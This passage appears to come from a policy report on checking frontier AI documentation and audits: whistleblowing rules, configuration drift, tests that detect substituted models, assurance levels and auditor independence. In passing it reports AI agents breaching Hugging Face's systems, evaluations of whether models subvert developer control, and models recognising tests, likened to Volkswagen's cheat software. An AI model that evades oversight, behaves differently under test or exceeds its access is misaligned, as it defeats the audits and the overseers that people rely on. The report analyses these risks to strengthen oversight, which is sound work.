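The Midas Project had to work from published documents, but OpenAI's staff saw three of the four warning signs before the breach began. An employee who knows of such a sign can report it to a regulator the same day, if they know where to send the report and aren't afraid of losing their job.

In the EU, staff can write directly to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. If a company dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had other reasons. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, though, and it is doubtful whether the directive protects them there.

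SB 53's protections are narrower than the EU directive's. They cover employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a package server may not qualify. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is high, so in June it would have been hard to argue that agents leaving notes on a server met the second test. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports to the authorities, but only if the report concerns a suspected legal violation.

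Large developers must also send monthly updates to employees who report through the anonymous internal channel, and pass the reports to directors and senior managers every quarter. A checker should ask how many reports there have been and follow several to their conclusion, as with alerts from a filter. If a company with thousands of employees has received no reports, it may have good practices or its employees may not trust the channel.

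A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may make staff more cautious. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

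The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An investigator would need the policies in force at the time, the messages to METR, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information. Either way, the case shows a gap in the law for people who work with outside evaluators. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem, but not reports to a private organization such as METR. A researcher who tells an evaluator more than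 the company has approved can't rely on that protection.

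## Keeping documents and audit findings up to date

Even if a checker confirms every claim about Heron in September, some may no longer be true in October, because developers keep changing a model's instructions, tools and filters after release. They also often replace the model itself within months.

### What the law means by "up to date"

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date but sets no deadline. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) tells signatories to update it for "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, and to give the AI Office the latest documentation on request. It doesn't explain which changes are relevant.

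The rules for Model Reports are more specific. Under the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The chapter's examples are:

- one of the conditions that the signatory listed as ending its justification has occurred;
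- more training, new tools or more computation per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. For other required updates, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, they will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Each update needs a version number, a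 date and a log of what changed and why.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California's law and the public summary of its EU framework. It describes these duties more loosely than the Code does. The Code's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the tools and permissions it has) are all unchanged. OpenAI's version applies if the capabilities "have not materially changed". Giving a model access to customers' email would change its affordances but perhaps not its capabilities, so OpenAI might see no need for an update. The full version that the AI Office receives may be stricter, so the Office should check it.

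California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have almost identical rules on revision. Both require a transparency report for new models and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither defines that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each company can set its own threshold.

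| Document | What requires a revision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Relevant changes, including new versions | None stated |
| EU Model Report | The case for accepting the risk is materially weaker | Before release for a deliberate change; otherwise a reasonable time |
| EU Model Report for the most capable models | Passage of time, with three exceptions | Every six months |
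| EU Safety and Security Framework | Doubts about its adequacy or the signatory's adherence | Assessment at least every 12 months; updates without undue delay |
| California and New York frameworks | A yearly review, or a material modification | Publication within 30 days of a modification |
| California and New York transparency reports | A new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment |

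The published framework in California or New York may differ from the one staff are following for up to 30 days. New York also requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes. But the required information is names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a renewal wouldn't show how a model has changed unless the new state office asks for more.

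It is also unclear whether a developer breaks the ban on false statements by leaving a report online after it is no longer true. Both laws forbid a developer to "make" such a statement, and the report was accurate when the developer made it.

### How a document becomes false while the weights stay the same

Configuration drift is change in a deployed system after someone documented or tested it. Suppose Heron's developer makes four changes, none of which touches the weights:

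| Change | What it makes false | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can now search the web | "Heron has no internet access" | The score of 34 per cent, but only for Heron without web search |
| A new system prompt | The copy of the prompt in the Model Report | Descriptions of training |
| The filter blocks requests at a risk score of 0.8 instead of 0.5 | "The filter catches 95 per cent of dangerous requests" | "A filter screens every request" |
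| Software routes easy questions to a cheaper model | "Customers who choose Heron get answers from Heron" | Every claim about Heron itself |

A hash of the weights would match the documentation in all four cases. The loosened filter is probably the easiest change to miss. An engineer can loosen a filter by editing one number, perhaps because customers complained about false alarms, and a Model Report that mentions only that the filter exists would still be accurate.

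Zhao and colleagues would check that a deployed agent is the documented one by comparing identifiers from records of its runs with the documented versions. The identifiers have to cover the model, the definitions of its tools, and each control, such as an approval step. Zhao and colleagues warn that documentation of a model may not cover the controls around it at all. If the developer never documented an approval step, the agent would still match its documentation after the step was removed.

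### Audits that outlast the model

Suppose an auditor had started work on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 10 February 2026, when Fortune reported on its release. By mid-July, OpenAI had at least two newer models. GPT-5.5 must have been out by 9 July, because ConductAtlas (2026), a website that automatically tracks changes to companies' policy pages, logged an edit to the model's system card that day. GPT-5.6 Sol was running some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

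| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's models | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.3-Codex is out | Starts |
| 10 May | | A three-month audit ends |
| 9 July at the latest | GPT-5.5 is out | |
| 13 July at the latest | GPT-5.6 Sol is in use inside OpenAI | |
| 10 August | | A six-month audit ends |

The six-month audit would have ended after two newer models came out. The three-month audit would have described OpenAI's newest model for at most 60 days, and possibly not at all, because GPT-5.5 may have come out well before July. Its findings could still have helped customers who kept using GPT-5.3-Codex, but a regulator would have learned little from them about what most new customers were getting.

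This pace also weakens the Code's six-month rule. A model that stops being among its developer's most capable after three months never reaches the deadline. The developer must write a new Model Report for the successor, but nobody has to review the older model on a schedule, even if many customers still use it.

Auditors can partly avoid the problem by assessing what changes slowly separately from what changes quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of governance and safety culture, reviews after major events such as releases and serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of a service's behavior and changes to its configuration. An auditor who already knows how a company approves releases and secures its weights could then spend the short time before a new release on what is new about the model. How long each kind of audit takes depends on the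 level of assurance it is meant to provide.

### When a finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. For Heron's filter, a finding might read:

> On 15 September, version 3 of the filter, set to block at 0.5, caught 285 of 300 dangerous test requests. This finding expires on 15 March, or earlier if the developer changes the filter's version or setting, lets requests reach Heron without passing through the filter, or replaces Heron.

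When something changes, only the findings it affects should lapse. Loosening a filter doesn't change how much compute went into training Heron, so a confirmed compute figure stays valid until the developer trains the model further. This keeps the work manageable, since much of a technical file describes past events.

If an audit finding lapses when a condition fails, someone has to notice the failure, and often only the developer can. A developer that has loosened its filter has little incentive to announce that a favourable finding no longer applies. The auditor therefore needs a contract that requires notice of such changes, or a direct feed of the production servers' settings. A lapsed finding means that nobody has checked the current filter, which may still work.

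Small changes can add up to a material one without any of them triggering a review. Suppose four updates each raise Heron's laboratory-troubleshooting score by four percentage points. The developer might reasonably call each one immaterial, but together they take Heron from 34 to 50 per cent, the threshold for the next risk tier. To catch this, the developer or auditor has to compare each version with the last fully assessed one rather than with its immediate predecessor.

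Incident reports can trigger a review sooner than revised documents can. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, then follow up at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. New York will allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, though only for the narrower category of critical safety incidents. All of these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe that it happened, so they would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The Code also covers near misses, which is more useful here because the crashed package server on 5 July was arguably one.

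### Version stamps and automatic alerts

A developer can record a model's whole configuration in a single file: the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the filter's version and settings, the routing rules, and the limit on reasoning. Software can write this file, compute its hash and add a date whenever an engineer changes anything. The regulator could receive only the hashes and ask for the contents when it needs them. An inspector who wants to know what Heron's customers were using on 3 October could then find the exact settings, if the software that writes the file reads them from the production servers.

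A changed hash shows that a page has changed, but not whether the change matters. ConductAtlas recorded different hashes for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 7 and 9 September 2026. OpenAI had removed a title, added a loading indicator and rearranged links to other articles, but had not changed the framework itself. Two edits to the GPT-5.5 system card page in July also changed only related links. A regulator that opened an inquiry every time a hash changed would waste most of its effort. It would do better to compute hashes of the text and settings alone, and have software sort the differences by which documented claims they affect.

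### Identifying a model from its answers

Version stamps still depend on the developer's records. An outsider can look for independent evidence in the model's answers, since models differ in their word choice.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for services that secretly send some customers' requests to a cheaper model. It requires the weights of the advertised model. The auditor sends 200 different prompts, keeps one answer to each, and runs the advertised model over those answers to see how probable it finds each token. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the average surprisal that the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² the variance, then an answer's score is:

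z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Answers that the model wrote itself should score around zero and rarely above 3. If their scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one in 740 would exceed 3, so a batch of 200 would usually contain none.

Substitute models are harder to detect because honest services use different system prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). These differences tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces a few unusual answers. The test therefore first finds the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model.

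On 26 honest services running two open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. To measure detection, the experimenters mixed a substitute's answers with genuine ones. When the substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Results for Qwen3.8-27B under typical user settings show how much depends on the substitute:

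| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Sibling model of a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The result in the last row is a problem for regulators, because a developer that serves a different model from the documented one is quite likely to be using an earlier version of it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help in that case. In the main experiments, a substitute wrote at most 25 per cent of the answers, so they don't show what happens when it writes all of them. The temperature adjustment might then hide some of the difference.

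The test costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, which is trivial compared with other checks. An auditor could therefore run it daily, but a false alarm rate of 6.9 per cent would mean about 25 false alarms a year for each service. If the auditor repeated the test after every alarm and acted only on two in a row, there would be fewer than two false alarms a year. At a detection rate of 69 per cent, a substitution would trigger two alarms in a row on nearly half of all days, so one that lasted a week would almost certainly be detected.

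*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether a second model has taken over partway through a single conversation. Its method wrongly flagged 2 to 7 per cent of 340 honest conversations, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In conversations of 16 turns, two of its three scores detected every takeover once the auditor had examined eight turns.

The changes a test detects depend on the score it uses. A score based on the model's own probabilities flagged a new temperature setting in every conversation, while scores from classifiers mainly flagged a change of model. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore new temperatures and default system prompts, so it would miss much of the configuration drift described above. An auditor would want a tolerant test to detect substituted weights and a stricter one to detect changed settings. Neither test would detect a looser filter unless the prompts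 included requests that the filter used to block.

For a closed model like Heron, the auditor also needs a trustworthy reference for comparing the model's answers. The European Commission can demand the weights. A private auditor could save a large set of answers during the audit, while there is good evidence of which checkpoint is running, and compare later answers with them. If the auditor collected the reference answers from the public service, a substitute model already in place would pass the comparison.

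### Whether updating produces knowledge

Developers can object that all this will produce paperwork rather than knowledge. Safety engineers have less time to test the model when they have to revise reports. A regulator that receives thirty versions of a Model Report may read none of them properly, and staff can meet a deadline by changing only the date and a few sentences.

The objection is persuasive against revising prose on a fixed schedule. The Code already partly allows for it, since signatories can reuse assessments that are still appropriate and skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed. The objection is much weaker against configuration records, because software can write them without taking up an engineer's time and a checker needs them to establish what was running on a given day. It also fails when a developer gives a model new tools, because nobody knows how the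 model will use them until someone tests it.

The AI Office can use the change logs to tell which kind of updating a company is doing. For each entry, it can check whether the developer ran a new test, corrected a false claim or altered a safeguard. If ten updates in a row contain none of these, the Office should ask for fewer reports and more raw test results. If the configuration file shows a new tool and a looser filter over the same period, the developer has been updating the wrong parts of its documentation.

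## Judging how far an auditor's opinion can be relied on

Most readers of an audit of a frontier developer will never see the logs, transcripts or weights behind it. They have to judge how far to rely on it by what the auditor could examine and what the auditor stood to lose by reporting bad news.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that every audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels. The level shows how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not it is favorable to the developer. In a level 3 audit, for example, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

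| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, brief adversarial testing, interviews with key staff | Feasible; early pilots done |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs and data, compute records, records of decisions | Repeating some of the company's tests, confirming that the audited model is the one in use, comparing policy with what staff do | Early to mid-2026 |
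| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring, accounting for compute, reviewing major decisions as staff make them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers, and its buildings at short notice | Several independent teams, tests of hardware for tampering, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

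Levels 1 and 2 are mainly for finding mistakes, and levels 3 and 4 are also for finding lies. Suppose Heron's developer ran eleven evaluations and reported eight. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and would probably never hear of the other three. A level 2 auditor reads samples of the testing logs and could find them if the developer had reported only the flattering results, but would probably miss them if the developer had deliberately kept those runs out of the records it offered for sampling. A level 3 auditor can examine any system and account for the compute, which makes the runs much harder to hide. Level 4 is for a developer that might tamper with the monitoring itself.

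A clean opinion from an audit at a lower level should therefore reassure readers more about carelessness than about fraud. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a Model Report contains a serious honest mistake and a 5 per cent chance of a serious deception. If the audit catches nine in ten such mistakes but only one in five deceptions, a clean opinion cuts the chance of a mistake to about 2 per cent but the chance of a deception only to 4 per cent. These detection rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Someone could measure them by planting errors in a set of records and counting how many each kind of audit finds.

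The proposal comes from people with an interest in it. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute isn't trying to become the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose business is testing models. They are frank about how much a cheap audit misses, which does little to promote the audits available today. Their dates for the higher levels may be too optimistic.

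### Whether any audit has reached level 2

No audit published by early December 2026 appears to have met level 2. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, and Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first level 1 audits. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, which was far too short for level 2.

The closest candidate has only just begun. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot in which outsiders work inside the company, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

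- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
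- Goodfire, which studies models' internal computations, will help to monitor and debug training.

Apollo's part is closest to level 2. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which first give Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. That is roughly the depth and duration of a level 2 audit. But level 2 also includes compute records, release checklists and a check that the audited model is the one customers use, and Apollo's announced subjects include none of these.

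The pilot also gives outside researchers less than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. It appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Giving each team only what its task needs protects trade secrets, but somebody at OpenAI must then agree that a file is relevant before an assessor can read it. Assessors could therefore miss the most important file if nobody has noticed that it is relevant.

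Apollo's work could reach level 2 on one question while OpenAI's governance remains unexamined. A single level for a whole company would hide that gap, so an auditor would do better to state a level for each finding.

### Who pays, who chooses the questions and who edits the report

Companies usually pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that were badly wrong. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB, which now inspects the auditors of American public companies.

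Better evidence about payment comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For about half the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

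The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment. Chimney pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's dangerous abilities, on which two competent teams could honestly disagree. Still, all three changes would be possible for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company pay at levels 1 and 2, and require other funding only from level 3.

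Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face breach, but it still needed OpenAI to grant it access, and it will need that again. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the field's independence. An evaluator with few other companies to work with has a reason to stay on good terms with both.

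The choice of questions matters as much as the money. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wants outside assessors to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, provided the report still describes what the assessor originally found. If the report describes only the repaired system, readers will think the company's controls had been working all along.

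Under METR's terms for the new pilot, OpenAI selected the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can therefore investigate a surprising result further, but it can't switch to a different run that looks more worrying.

Control over publication is harder to get right. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

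That last condition could keep readers from learning about omissions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody ever ran a certain safety test. Apollo might find no record to confirm this, because the test never happened. If OpenAI also declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers might never learn about the missing test.

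### Past and future contracts

Earlier work for a company may also make an auditor less independent of it. The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the Commission, when it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, to consider the expert's contracts with the model's provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and whether it has appointed the expert before. Each expert must declare their interests.

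The regulation requires the Commission to weigh these ties but doesn't make any one of them disqualifying. This leaves room for favouritism, but a ban on recent contracts with any provider would exclude Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the most experienced organizations in the field, because they all have current agreements with OpenAI. The words "at least" also allow the Commission to look back further than a year, which it should do for an expert who once helped to design the safeguards under examination.

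The rule is weaker on future work. An expert must stay independent for the length of the appointment, but the regulation sets no waiting period before the expert may work for the provider. An expert who hopes for a later contract has a reason to be lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, is stricter. A firm can't audit a platform if it did other work on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise to do none for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods before and after an audit.

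Some ties don't fit neatly under any of these rules. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says its arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should give it less weight as an independent opinion.

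### Who checks the auditors

An independent auditor isn't necessarily competent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says that in June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop, tentatively planned for 15 July, on what outside evaluators should have to demonstrate when developers hire them under the Code of Practice. The requirements under discussion were separate from those for experts the Commission appoints itself.

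The Office chose participants for their experience in evaluating models or for influential writing on the subject. Many of them presumably want to be hired as evaluators, so they were helping to write the entry requirements for their own profession. It would be hard to write good requirements without them, but the Office could limit the conflict of interest by also asking people who audit banks or aircraft makers and have nothing to gain from the requirements.

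Two voluntary standards already exist, but Bodkin and colleagues explain that each covers little. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a checklist that evaluators can use to show a basic level of independence, access and openness. It doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the model. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates. Its auditors check that a company has management processes, which doesn't establish that every request passes through Heron's filter.

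Reformers have proposed three stronger arrangements:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Auditors earn certificates for particular kinds of work, and can lose them | Tests competence in general, not whether a given audit was honest |
| An overseer of auditors | A non-profit body inspects audits and can bar bad auditors; the government approves its standards | Needs its own experts and access to confidential files |
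| Licensed private regulators | The government requires developers to have a licensed private body verify their compliance | Developers may choose the most lenient body |

Brundage and colleagues want both accreditation for auditors and an overseer modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). With accreditation, a team could qualify to test for biological risks without also qualifying to judge how well a company protects its model weights.

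PCAOB staff estimated that 46 per cent of the audits the board inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the auditors were licensed firms working to detailed standards in a profession more than a century old, so AI auditors are unlikely to do better at first. Without an overseer, nobody would know their error rate.

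The third proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026), as described by Bodkin and colleagues, who include Hadfield. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that the proposed private regulators would regulate. The plan has an advantage over accreditation because developers would have to submit to a check. The danger is that private regulators would compete for customers by being lenient. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the government could counter this by assigning regulators at random and repeating some of their work. Random assignment would remove much of the competition that makes private regulators attractive, though they could still compete to win licences.

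Repeating a sample of the work seems more useful for catching bad audits than any certificate. An overseer might choose one finding in twenty and ask a second team to try to reproduce it from the original evidence. That only works if the first auditor kept the evidence and the developer's contract allows a second team to see it.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

Six American companies will soon have auditors, even if these questions remain unsettled. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.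 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if Heron's developer deliberately loosened its filter, the filter would still be operating as intended and an auditor could honestly approve it.

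The companies agreed at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors are therefore due to start before the standards exist, and those standards are internal. The December statement also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than the accord's wording.

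Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The accord's published terms also leave out most of what other audit rules specify.

| Auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the full findings | Other work for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed under the EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Weighed for at least the previous 12 months |
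| Auditor under the Digital Services Act | The platform | The law | Regulators; the public version may omit confidential parts | None on the same matters for 12 months before and after |
| Auditor at proposed level 3 | Someone other than the company | The auditor, who may examine anything | An oversight body | Strict limits and disclosure |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Only "operating as intended" | The board committee receives reports | Not set |

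Audit firms have criticised the gaps in the accord. Avani Desai, who runs the AI assurance firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would profit from rules that favour established auditors, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the accord.

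According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its pilot with Apollo and the others as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If such a pilot is enough, a company can comply with a few short studies of questions it helped to choose. A competing developer could comply equally well by hiring a large accounting firm to review its paperwork. To judge what either opinion was worth, a reader would need to know the auditor's terms of engagement, not just that there was an auditor.

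### New York City's audits of hiring software

Older audit rules have a measurable track record. In each of the three cases below, the checkers were formally independent, but the checks failed or came late for other reasons.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias in the year before using it, and must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped to develop or sell the software, or have a financial interest in its maker or the employer. For each group of candidates, the auditor divides the share that the software selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratios it publishes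 are very low.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that candidates are supposed to receive. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or uses no such software.

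In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test it, three quarters of their calls about hiring software went to the wrong place.

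The agency failed to notice that some required documents didn't exist. The students and the Comptroller's staff found the gap by starting from a list of companies instead of the submitted audits. Missing documents should be easier to spot in frontier AI, since there are few developers and the AI Office would notice if one sent no Model Report. New York is a much closer comparison when a developer decides privately that a duty doesn't apply, for example by judging that a change to its model isn't "substantial" enough to need a new report under SB 53. A regulator that wants to avoid New York's result should ask developers for their decisions not to report as well as their reports.

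### Audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act has a stricter audit system. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor must give an opinion on each legal obligation. The social network X had to comply from August 2023, and the first audit reports on large platforms came out in late November 2024.

By then the Commission had investigated X itself, reading internal documents and interviewing experts. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and announced three preliminary findings in July 2024: X's blue checkmarks misled users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check, its public archive of advertisements didn't work properly, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission confirmed all three in December 2025 and fined X €120 million.

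The Commission published its view before X's auditor did, so this sequence can't show that the auditor overlooked anything the Commission later discovered. But a yearly audit was too slow to provide the first warning. Most of the evidence was also open to outsiders, who could buy a checkmark or search the archive. An AI regulator can similarly use an ordinary customer account, for example to test whether a documented filter blocks requests, but not to learn about a research model that only staff can reach.

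The case of Temu, an online marketplace, is a clearer test of a document's reliability, though the document was the company's own risk assessment and not an audit. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's October 2024 assessment was inaccurate and relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. Testers posing as ordinary customers had found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics.

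Temu couldn't prepare for purchases it didn't know were tests. A regulator can keep an AI developer equally unaware by using ordinary accounts, but the model may still recognise a test from the content of the request. Mystery shopping for AI therefore needs realistic requests, preferably adapted from real conversations with private details removed.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests at government laboratories, which had no commercial reason to be lenient. The cars' software detected official tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

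American rules required manufacturers to list any software that weakened a car's pollution controls, but Volkswagen left such software out of its applications. An official who read the application and repeated the laboratory test would have found no discrepancy. A level 2 AI audit could be deceived in the same way if it relied mainly on repeating the developer's own tests.

Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed a laboratory test on rollers. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the excess was not common to all diesel engines.

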